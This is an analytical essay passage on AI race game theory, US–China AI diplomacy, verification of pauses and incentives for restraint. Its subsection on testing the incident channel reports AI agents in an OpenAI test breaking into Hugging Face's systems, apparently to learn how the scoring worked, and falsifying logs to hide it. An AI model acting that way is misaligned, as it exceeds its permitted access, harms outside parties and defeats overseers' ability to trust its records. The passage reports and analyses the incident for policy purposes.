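In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and more safety slows it down. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works without disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. When e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

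Armstrong and colleagues found that more enmity raises the risk and that extra teams usually do. Surprisingly, more information about capabilities raises it too. For two teams with enmity e = 1 and maximum capability μ = 2, their formulas give a risk of zero if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both.

A team that doesn't know where it stands has an even chance of winning. If it drops a precaution, there is a 50% chance that it will be the one to suffer, and it gains only a little speed in return. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, because it is unlikely to win otherwise. If two teams know that they are nearly level, each cuts its precautions to get past the other. The leader's safety level then equals its lead divided by the enmity (e), so at e = 1 a lead of 0.25 means a 75% chance of disaster. A team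 that learns it is far ahead is reassured, but if it was already taking every precaution, it can't become any safer.

Adding a third team would raise the 42% to 53%, while keeping two teams and halving their enmity would lower it to 23%. The teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. But when enmity is low and μ is small, it can be safer for every team to know all the capabilities than for each to know only its own.

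This is not an argument against inspections. The teams learn about each other's capabilities, but they have made no promises that anyone could check. They also choose only once, so they cannot respond to what a rival does, and a team that gets bad news can only take fewer precautions.

### Four situations for two states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. The paper is a May 2026 preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Most of the seven authors are philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The institute therefore has a stake in concluding that a moratorium is feasible, though readers can check the paper's algebra themselves.

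Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to race or pause. A pause removes the risk entirely, but it makes the state slower. If the winner raced, there is a 15% risk of losing control. Four variables decide what happens:

- The capability gap is how far the frontrunner is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser does just as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
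- The cost of losing control, C, is relative to a safe win, which is worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how far luck can overturn the frontrunner's lead.

Depending on these variables, the two states find themselves in one of four situations.

| Situation | Stable result | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | C is low, particularly when the states are nearly level |
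| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each would pause if it were sure of the other |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | There is a clear lead, and C is too low to stop the laggard |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | C is high |

For two exactly level states, this works much like the invented game. Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, racing is the only stable result up to C = 1.6, Trust applies from 1.6 to 8.9, and Safe Harmony applies above 8.9. Lowering the winner's advantage to 0.7 moves the two boundaries to 0.8 and 5.9. Raising σ to 0.2 instead moves them to 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then gives less of an advantage.

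The invented game has no counterpart to subversion, which requires one state to be ahead. Suppose that W and σ keep their original values, but one state is ahead and would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, this frontrunner pauses even if the laggard races. The laggard does race, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. A lead can therefore make the leading state more careful and the other state more reckless.

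A little experimental evidence supports the second half of this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player's position in the race and its opponent's behaviour both helped explain unsafe choices. But these findings came from exploratory analyses that the researchers had not preregistered. The players also risked only their own payoffs, whereas a state that loses control of AI endangers everyone.

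The model's assumptions favor a moratorium, because a pause brings the risk down to zero and one of the two states still gets superintelligence in the end. Real governments that paused would not know how long the pause had to last or whether it would work. One state always wins in the formulas, so σ measures luck, although Roussel and colleagues also describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. The model therefore does not show what states would do if they suspected that superintelligence was impossible.

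### When rivals can watch and respond

The first two models reduce a race to a single choice. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia University, instead models two firms that can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. The paper is a preprint from September 2026 and has not been peer reviewed. Fudenberg and Koh wrote it after several company leaders had called for a slower pace. It concerns firms that maximise profits, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

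A firm's speed ranges from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). Safety research advances at a constant speed, g, which is less than 1 and does not depend on the firms. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes further, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability improves and shrink at a lower rate β as its rival's capability improves. To *pace* is to advance at the same speed as safety research, g.

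Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two cutoffs. The first, (1 − g)(α − β), is the extra growth in profits that each firm gets when both race instead of pacing. If the hazard is below this cutoff, two firms that are level will not pace indefinitely. Each earns more from a joint race than from joint pacing, even allowing for the risk, so they are not trapped. The rest of the world may be much worse off, but the firms in the model do not take its losses into account.

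The second cutoff, (1 − g)α, is the extra growth that a firm gets by racing against a rival that races anyway. If the hazard lies between the two cutoffs, joint racing and joint pacing are both stable, so this is again an assurance game. One example has cutoffs of 0.5 and 1 and a hazard of 0.9. Two level firms would each get 0.40 by pacing and about 0.345 by racing. But if its rival never slows down, a firm with a small lead gets only 0.340 by slowing down for a while, so it prefers to keep racing. Above the second cutoff, constant racing by both firms is no longer stable in the basic model, because the leader gains by slowing down even if its rival does not.

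The basic model no longer has a prisoner's dilemma. Firms that are level with each other and start within the limits of safety research can keep pacing whenever this is better for them than racing, because a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to notice and do the same.

The dilemma returns once firms can hide their progress. Suppose rivals see a firm's new capabilities only when it deploys a model, some time after developing it. If safety research advances at half of full speed and the lag is six months, a firm that races in secret can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of risk, firms can keep pacing only up to a certain lag. If the lag is longer, they race, although both would rather pace.

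Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to outside evaluators embedded in the company. None of the six texts compared earlier sets rules for the use of models inside companies before release, and this finding makes that omission more serious.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information is dangerous, but their model describes different circumstances from this one. Visibility helps when a party can respond to a rival's acceleration before the race is over, because the expected response deters the rival from accelerating. If a breakthrough could decide the race within days, there would be no time to respond, and learning that a rival was close might only cause panic. Visibility is therefore more useful if governments arrange it early.

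The leader also has to give up a lot under pacing. In the version Fudenberg and Koh study most closely, the leader waits while the firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up. Applied to states, this would mean the United States slowing down while Chinese companies caught up, which any American president would find very hard to defend. In the model, the leader never waits if safety research is too far behind at the start.

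### Who is racing, and what they know

The two newer models have only two players. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a November working paper by an economist at Texas A&M University, models three competing AI companies. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common rule limiting their research would extend the period to 69 months and reduce the probability to about 4%.

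These numbers are illustrative, not predictions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan's distinction between two reasons for racing matters more. Each company counts only its own share of the harm it risks, which resembles free-riding, and each wants to win the prize. Removing the contest for the prize before the other cause closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe probability between the race and the common rule. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, these figures fall to 69% and 44%.

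But Gan did not measure how much companies care about winning. The paper infers this from an assumption that racing companies put half of their computing power into research. If that assumption is wrong, the split between the two causes is wrong too. The paper also finds that one company slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule would. This is easier to believe, since the company's rivals have little reason to slow down as much as it does.

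Actors within each state also have their own incentives. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American administration faces an election every four years, which may favour choices that damage the country later. A company can lose no more than everything it has, while a catastrophe could harm its country far more. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a similar problem with AI agents that nobody has checked, where companies keep the gains and spread the risk across society. Two governments could therefore be in an assurance game with each other while their companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each government would then have to restrain its own companies as well as reassure its rival.

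All the models also assume that the players know the risk and agree on it, which is false. In the surveys that Roussel and colleagues cite, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and the rest saw less. The 15% risk in their model is a judgement loosely based on such surveys. If the risk from racing were 5% instead of 15%, racing would be the only stable result under their formulas for two evenly matched states until C reached 2.9, rather than 1.6.

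Public letters from experts, opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration and the new government institutes for AI safety have been cited as evidence that governments increasingly see a loss of control as damaging. They show that concern grew between 2023 and 2025, but not that the perceived damage grew relative to the prize for winning the race, because governments may have raised their estimate of the prize just as much. The United States has since declined to back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which suggests that official concern there has not risen steadily.

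A further assumption is that slowing down makes AI safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they set out the case against this assumption. Researchers may need very capable models, both to study and to help with the research, before they can learn to control such models, in which case a slower race would also slow safety research. Fudenberg and Koh exclude this possibility by assuming that safety research advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. Gan shows that if the danger comes only from having powerful models in use, and researchers learn nothing about safety in the meantime, a delay just prolongs the exposure.

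### Whether a lead protects

The most serious objection to restraint is that a lead is itself a source of safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in an influential series of essays in June 2024, urging the United States to compete fiercely, partly because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A country that is two years ahead can spend a year on safety and still finish first, while a country that is two weeks ahead has no such room. The leader could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

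In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team with a larger lead takes more precautions when all teams know each other's capabilities. This partly supports the view that a lead improves safety. But teams in the model receive their leads by chance, before they choose their level of safety. A country that gets its lead by cutting precautions has already given up some of the safety that the lead was supposed to provide.

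Suppose that, in the invented game, a country racing alone could use its lead to reduce the risk from 15% to 5%. Racing alone would then be better than joint restraint until C reached 10. But once C was above 2.5, a country that expected the other to race would do better to hold back. When C is between 2.5 and 10, each country does best by doing the opposite of the other. Game theorists call this *chicken*. Each country wants to be the one that races, but if both race, both get their worst result. Aschenbrenner's strategy therefore works only if China accepts second place, and a Chinese strategist could make the same argument for a Chinese lead.

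In the preprint *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that China would accept it. They point out that states have sometimes gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They add that AI might not lead to war, because both countries have nuclear weapons and policymakers may not take superintelligence seriously until it exists. They also object to Aschenbrenner's assumption that the United States would use its lead to work on safety, because the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its developers intend.

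The argument for racing also depends heavily on how much the winner gains. Its supporters usually expect a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to take control of every other country. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the first country to develop AGI would have such an advantage. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat the countermeasures that protect a nuclear deterrent. Others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. The size of the winner's gain, W, matters a great deal in the model of Roussel and colleagues. If W is below about 0.39, two evenly matched states with σ = 0.1 can sustain a joint pause even if they lose nothing in a catastrophe beyond the benefits they would have had.

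These replies show that a decisive advantage is unproven, but not that it is impossible. If AI systems begin to improve themselves very quickly, a short lead could become a long one before a rival can copy anything. The critics quoted here are also fewer than they seem, because Leonard Dung is an author of all three papers that argue against racing.

It is also unclear whether China is racing towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think that it does not yet appear to be, and cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that American sources created nearly all of the story that China is racing. They also note that the United States has allowed some sales of advanced chips to China, which a government in an all-out race would be unlikely to do. By contrast, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, points to an announcement by Alibaba's chief executive of a roadmap towards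 superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. A company's plan is weak evidence of what its government intends, but in an assurance game, simply believing that a rival is racing gives a government a reason to race too.

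## Trust and checking between rivals: the United States and China

In an assurance game, each government holds back only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to do the same. **Trust** is this kind of belief about what another party will do. It doesn't require goodwill, since a government can detest its rival and still expect it to keep a particular promise. **Verification** is how one party checks whether another is keeping an agreement, and it gives a government evidence for its trust or a reason to withdraw it.

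The invented game from the last section shows how much this evidence can matter. At C = 3.5, a country had to be about 86% sure of the other's restraint before it would hold back. Suppose it starts out only 50% sure, and each visit by its inspectors has a 60% chance of catching a cheat and no chance of accusing an honest country. Its confidence should rise to about 71% after one clean visit and to just over 86% after a second, which is enough for it to hold back. Verification can therefore be useful even if inspectors miss a cheat on four visits in ten, but they have to know what they are looking for.

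### Why a number is easier to check than a principle

Suppose the United States and China agree not to use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train any AI system. A hundred thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 29 days to reach that limit. An inspector who knows how many chips a data centre has, and how long they ran, can work out whether it could have broken the agreement. A country could still split the work between undeclared sites, so inspectors would also need a reliable count of all its chips.

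Inspectors could not verify a promise to keep AI under human control by counting objects. They would need to see how people inside companies and ministries make decisions. Even then, two honest inspectors could watch the same officer approve a machine's recommendation and disagree about whether she was in control.

Finke (2026), a researcher at ETH Zürich, points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on training computation would not pause AI, because developers would keep improving their data and algorithms. A government could keep to the cap and still end up with the kind of system it had signed the agreement to prevent. Finke describes a general trade-off between conditions that capture the real risk and conditions that everyone can verify.

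### From the September summit to Shenzhen

The 2026 talks produced no numerical limits. They began to take shape on 20 September, when Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, four days before Xi's summit with Trump in Washington. Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as wanting to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. China's state news agency reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI". The talks did not cover chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

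After the summit, the two governments gave closely matching accounts of the dialogue and the incident channel, except that the United States used the term "super intelligence" and China used "artificial intelligence". Both governments said the next round of talks would be in November, according to The Korea Times and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Trump wrote that Xi had seemed to like the American term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept using its own.

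The difference in names is mostly harmless, but it could matter when officials decide whether an event is an "SI incident". No incident so far would qualify in the narrow sense that researchers use. Neither account defined an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. A week after the summit, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the system as a plan Washington had yet to propose.

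On 28 September, a foreign journalist told Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, that the arrangement reflected American thinking more than Chinese. China had long favoured a broad approach that included ethical rules and human control, while the United States preferred a narrow one limited to safety and alerts. According to the Hong Kong news agency ET Net, Guo did not dispute this. He said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to talk to the United States directly. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* adds that Bessent had suggested subjects for later rounds, including AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

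Bessent was more specific in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange the best methods each had for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed to establish a direct channel for serious incidents, which suggests the channel was not yet working. He warned his audience to have no illusions about the differences between the two governments.

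Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Neither government put their understanding on military AI in writing, and Bessent's account of it leaves its scope uncertain. In Lima in November 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The Shenzhen understanding covers many more decisions, but there is much less evidence of what the leaders agreed.

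The understanding would also be very hard to verify. Neither army is likely to let the other examine its command software, and either could change that software the day after an inspection. The understanding may not need much verification in peacetime, because generals have their own reasons for not letting a machine start a war. Verification would matter more in a crisis. Kitsch Liao told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. If each side suspected the other of removing people from decisions to save time, it would be under pressure to do the same, and nothing in the understanding could reassure it.

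The two militaries have kept talking about more familiar dangers. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that naval officers met in the same week as the summit to discuss rules for encounters at sea and in the air. It adds that Trump and Xi agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. But at the start of December, the militaries had still not finished a memorandum on preventing accidents that Beijing had announced in September. Trump and Xi were due to meet within days, for the fourth time that year. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes the slow progress on the memorandum to differing views within the American administration. If the two militaries need months to agree on a memorandum about accidents, a subject they have discussed for decades, an agreement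 on AI that includes inspections will probably take much longer.

### What each side refuses

The day after the September summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also rejected closer integration with China on AI, saying "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He put the American lead at a year or more, while Finke uses a figure of about seven months.

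Aschenbrenner valued a lead over China partly because it would give the United States room to slow down, but Trump treats restraint as a threat to that lead. Bessent agrees with Trump. According to The Straits Times, he said after the Shenzhen meeting that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using.

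China's refusals are less explicit. On 16 November a journalist asked the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine other countries. She said that no one should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive "small circles", according to China News Service. On the same day, the American government tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Asia Times (2026) had reported in July that Chinese commentators expected more controls and thought these would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient.

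It is harder to show that Beijing would refuse a slowdown, since Washington has not offered one. But a joint pause would keep the two countries in their present positions, with China second and still short of advanced chips. That is hard to reconcile with the equal right to develop AI that China claimed at Bletchley. The pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe, in which the leader waits for its rival to catch up, would suit China much better, but Trump has ruled it out.

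Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, the two governments can agree for now only on measures that don't weaken either side's position in the race, most obviously an incident channel.

### Testing the incident channel on a real incident

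Hugging Face is an American company that runs a website where developers, including Chinese ones, share AI models. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked.

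Whether the Hugging Face intrusion would have counted as an incident under the new channel depends on what triggers a report, and two of the specialists VOA interviewed proposed different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested reporting any case in which an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to internet resources in either country, which would include the intrusion. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The intrusion probably would not count by that standard, although it was a clear warning that developers had lost control of their agents.

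Timing would also have been a problem. From 16 to 20 July, the American government could have told Beijing that somebody had attacked Hugging Face, but not that the attacker was an AI system acting without instructions. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. An outside observer could not have told which kind the intrusion was. Governments that had to report every unexplained cyberattack would bury important alerts among reports of ordinary crime, but if they waited until they knew the cause, they would often report too late for the other side to protect itself.

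A government also has to know about an incident before it can report it. Triolo argued that each country would first need a domestic system requiring its main AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought they would probably also need technical staff for this.

The hardest problem is whether the other side would believe an alert. Suppose Chinese AI agents broke into an American power company and Beijing called to say that it was an accident. A government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. Washington would want to see the agents' records, but VOA reports that the agents in the Hugging Face case tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, so Beijing might hand over false records without knowing it. Sharing records would also reveal something about how capable its agents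 were, and Triolo expects the channel to last only if the two sides can protect sensitive information.

In September Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing research institute with ties to China's security ministry, argued for shared terms for AI risks and agreed levels of response instead of fixed red lines. Levels of response would help with some of the difficulties above. A minor event might prompt a message between technicians and a major one a call between leaders, so the governments would not need to choose one threshold for everything. They could also revise their first assessment as they learned more, as governments can with the international scale for nuclear accidents. Japan first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at level 4 out of 7, then raised it to 5 within a week and to 7 a month after the accident began.

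Response levels are also easier for rivals to accept than red lines, because they do not prohibit anything. The lack of prohibitions is also their main weakness, because governments would act only after something has gone wrong, which is of little use if the first serious failure cannot be reversed. A red line against systems that copy themselves without authorisation is meant to prevent such a failure. Governments could combine the two approaches by prohibiting a few things outright and using response levels for the rest.

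Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to start talking regularly before a crisis occurs. This seems right, since officials who already know each other will find it easier to judge an ambiguous alert. Talking can build some trust, but neither government could safely rely on it to show that the other was keeping an agreement to slow down.

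### What inspections give away

A country has to let its rival see things it would rather hide to prove it is keeping such an agreement. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this explains most failures to limit arms. An agreement needs enough openness to assure each side that the other is complying, but not so much that it endangers the country that opens up. Inspectors who can find a hidden missile, for example, can also tell their own air force where to bomb. Often no level of openness meets both conditions. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the inspections of Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the arms competition between the world wars, and the Cold War.

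Inspecting AI data centres raises a similar problem. A company's data centre may be using the same kind of chip to train a new model, serve customers and run software for an intelligence agency. An inspector who looks closely enough to rule out forbidden training might learn how the company trains its models or what the agency is doing, or even find a way to steal a model. China could also worry that complete inspections would show how many advanced chips it has, and so how well the American export controls are working.

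Bessent's call for more transparency and Trump's refusal to "open it up" therefore conflict less than they seem. A country can report its accidents without letting anyone into its laboratories, but it can't prove that it has paused unless it gives inspectors some access.

Narrower inspections would reveal less about the country being inspected. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use without reading any software, or use devices that report how much computation a data centre did but not what it was for. It is uncertain how well these methods would work against a determined cheat. Even a method that eventually found every violation would be useless if it found them too late.

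### Why a pause gets harder to police

In nuclear arms control, American officials had to consider whether they could respond to a violation in time. An assessment of the START treaty on strategic weapons treated gathering information, judging how much a violation mattered, and taking countermeasures in time as separate tasks. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same idea to a pause in AI and examines how the time available for countermeasures changes as the pause goes on. The November working paper is by the Texas A&M economist whose model of competing companies appeared in the last section.

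Suppose there are two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. At first the follower gets about 81% of its progress by learning from the leader, and the rest from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to learn, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. Now suppose both countries agree to a 36-month pause. They stop making their AI more capable, but continue safety research and keep adding chips to serve customers. Their computing power doubles every six months.

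The gap between the two countries' systems stays the same, but the longer the follower waits to cheat, the faster it could close the gap. It would need 12 months to catch up if it began on the first day, but only 5.7 months if it waited two years, by which time it would have 16 times as much computing power. Gan's title refers to this shrinking time to respond.

To find when the agreement would fail, Gan assigns each country four payoffs. A country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both would race. If inspectors discover cheating in time, the other country restarts its programme and the cheater gets 1.0. Once the chance of this reaches about 32%, the expected payoff from cheating is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5, no better than complying.

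Inspectors who have six months instead of 12 to reach that 32% must find violations twice as fast, which costs twice as much. Each country gains 1.5 from pausing instead of racing, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. The table shows how the cost grows.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Payoff from pausing after that cost |
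|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

By month 24, a country would do better by racing, which gets it 1.0. Gan calculates that the two countries can sustain the pause up to month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, they could sustain it up to month 31.8, when too little of the 36 months would remain for a cheat to catch up before the pause ended. If monitoring cost twice as much, they could not sustain a pause even at the start. If the leader needed two months to restart after cheating was discovered, the original limit of 18.9 months would fall to 10.9.

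The pause is also more fragile when the countries are more evenly matched. A follower that was six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. At the original cost of monitoring, an agreement with such a follower could never begin. American chip controls might therefore make a pause easier to sustain by keeping China further behind, even though they also make China less willing to discuss one.

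These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration and took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Other assumptions give very different results. In one variant, Gan replaces the mild risks in the payoff table with those from the scenario, in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At first, the leader would then rather let the follower cheat than restart the race, so its threat to respond is not credible. The pause is sustainable only from month 6.1, after safety research has made a race less deadly, until month 10.4. If development at full speed carries a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%, a pause is worth so little that it is barely sustainable.

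The model also assumes that a country that cheats gains something valuable as soon as its AI overtakes the leader's paused systems. In Gan's main example, a leader that waited out the full pause would still be the first to develop AI that surpasses human experts. Cheating therefore benefits a country only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance because the country could use it to attack.

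The model makes an agreement look easier than it would be in two more ways. First, a 32% chance of discovery is enough to deter a country that cares only about its average payoff, but a country that cheated anyway would escape detection about two times in three, and few presidents would tell their voters that this was adequate. Second, the cost of monitoring covers only resources such as staff and equipment. Gan acknowledges that the model leaves out the danger Coe and Vaynman describe. If inspectors also carried home useful knowledge about the leader's methods, the follower would learn faster and the time to respond would shrink further.

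The general point is more reliable than the dates. A country's ability to break out of a pause depends on its computing power as well as its current AI systems, so a pause becomes more dangerous to rely on as computing power grows. The two countries could prevent this by also agreeing not to add chips. But companies need new chips to serve their customers, so this would turn a pause in research into a limit on the whole industry.

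### Agreeing how to stop

If a pause can become unsafe over time, governments will want to know before joining how it will end. Finke examined earlier agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change, and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mainly cover withdrawal by a single dissatisfied state.

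Finke considers several ways of ending or loosening a cap on training computation. A fixed time limit is easy to verify, but companies that expected the cap to expire could spend its last months preparing to develop AI rapidly once it ended. A council of experts could instead decide when AI had become safe enough, which would follow the risk more closely. But the council might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the governments that appointed it, and those governments would resent being bound by its judgment. If there were no way out of the cap, a government that changed its mind would be more likely to cheat.

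The paper recommends that the cap last for a fixed period and that a new organisation, founded at the start, then specify the conditions for safe development. A state could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke bases the four months on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up with the leaders. The fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about four months, so members would be free to respond by the time that country was ready.

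This reasoning is sound for outsiders, but a shorter notice period also gives members less warning when one of them leaves. A government could build data centres, train staff and draw up plans while still complying, and then withdraw legally. The United States gave six months' notice before it left the treaty on missile defences in 2002. Russia could wait because nobody could build an effective shield in that time, but AI can advance much further in six months than missile defences could.

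Gan's model suggests that short, renewable pauses could be a partial solution. If a pause ends before the follower can catch up, the leader stays ahead even if it detects no cheating. At the start, a pause could last just under 12 months without inspections. After two years, the governments could safely extend it by less than six months at a time. But this protects only the leader, and the follower would still need a way to know that the leader had stopped. Each renewal would also give opponents of the pause another chance to end it.

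### Safety research that rivals can share

Gan also finds that the pause lasts longer if the follower matches the leader's safety research and both sides can verify this. In the main example, the pause would then be sustainable up to month 25.5 instead of 18.9, because a country gains less by abandoning cooperation as cooperation becomes safer. Rivals therefore have a reason to help each other with safety, although some safety research would also help a rival build more powerful systems.

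For *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Ben Bucknall and colleagues examined whether cooperation in each area could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. They concluded that research on verification methods and shared protocols were among the more suitable areas.

The testing methods that Bessent wants to exchange would need sorting in the same way. A rival would learn little it could use as a weapon from a test of whether a model resists being switched off. But a detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen could reveal which steps are difficult and what a useful answer looks like. The two governments could start by exchanging tests like the first and, for tests like the second, compare only how they run them and interpret the results.

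In Gan's example, verification research that halves the cost of monitoring extends the pause by 13 months, about twice as much as matched safety research does. A reliable way to count chips without reading what is on them would also help both countries, whichever was ahead. Yet Bessent did not list verification among the subjects for the dialogue in November.

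## Incentives for governments to join and accept stronger terms

Inspectors can show a government whether its rival is keeping an agreement, but a government that expects to lose by limiting AI will still refuse a limit unless somebody changes what it stands to gain or lose. An **incentive** is a change in what a party gains or loses by its choice, such as money for a government that joins or a trade ban on one that doesn't.

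### What a reward does to the race

In the invented race game, C was the harm a catastrophe would do to each country, relative to the whole benefit of very powerful AI. Racing was always the better choice when C was below 3.33, and holding back was always better when C was above 5. Between those values the countries faced an assurance game, in which holding back is better only if others hold back too.

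Suppose an outside fund pays a country 0.2 for holding back, whatever its rival does. If the rival also holds back, the country gets 0.7 by holding back and 1 − 0.15C by racing, so holding back is better when C is above 2. If the rival races, the country gets 0.2 − 0.15C by holding back and 0.5 − 0.25C by racing, so holding back is better when C is above 3. At C = 4, each country would need some trust in the other to hold back without the reward, but with it, each holds back even if it expects the other to race.

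The reward also helps governments agree when they differ about the danger. Without it, a government that estimated C at 2 would race against one that estimated C at 4, so both would race. If the fund paid slightly more than 0.2, the second government would hold back whatever the first did, and the first would then prefer to hold back too. They could agree even if the first still thought the second was exaggerating the danger.

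The terms of payment matter as well as the amount.

| When the fund pays 0.2 | Restraint is the better reply to restraint if C is above | Restraint is the better reply to racing if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.33 | 5 |
| Whenever a country holds back | 2 | 3 |
| Only if both hold back | 2 | 5 |
| Only to a country that holds back alone | 3.33 | 3 |

A reward for joint restraint makes agreement possible in more cases, but the countries still need to trust each other. Compensating a country that holds back alone is cheaper. At C = 4, both countries hold back without needing to trust each other, so the fund never has to pay. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) makes the related argument that a leading state could promise to share its gains, so that others would have less to fear from losing the race. But the state would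 have to keep that promise after winning, when it would least need others' cooperation.

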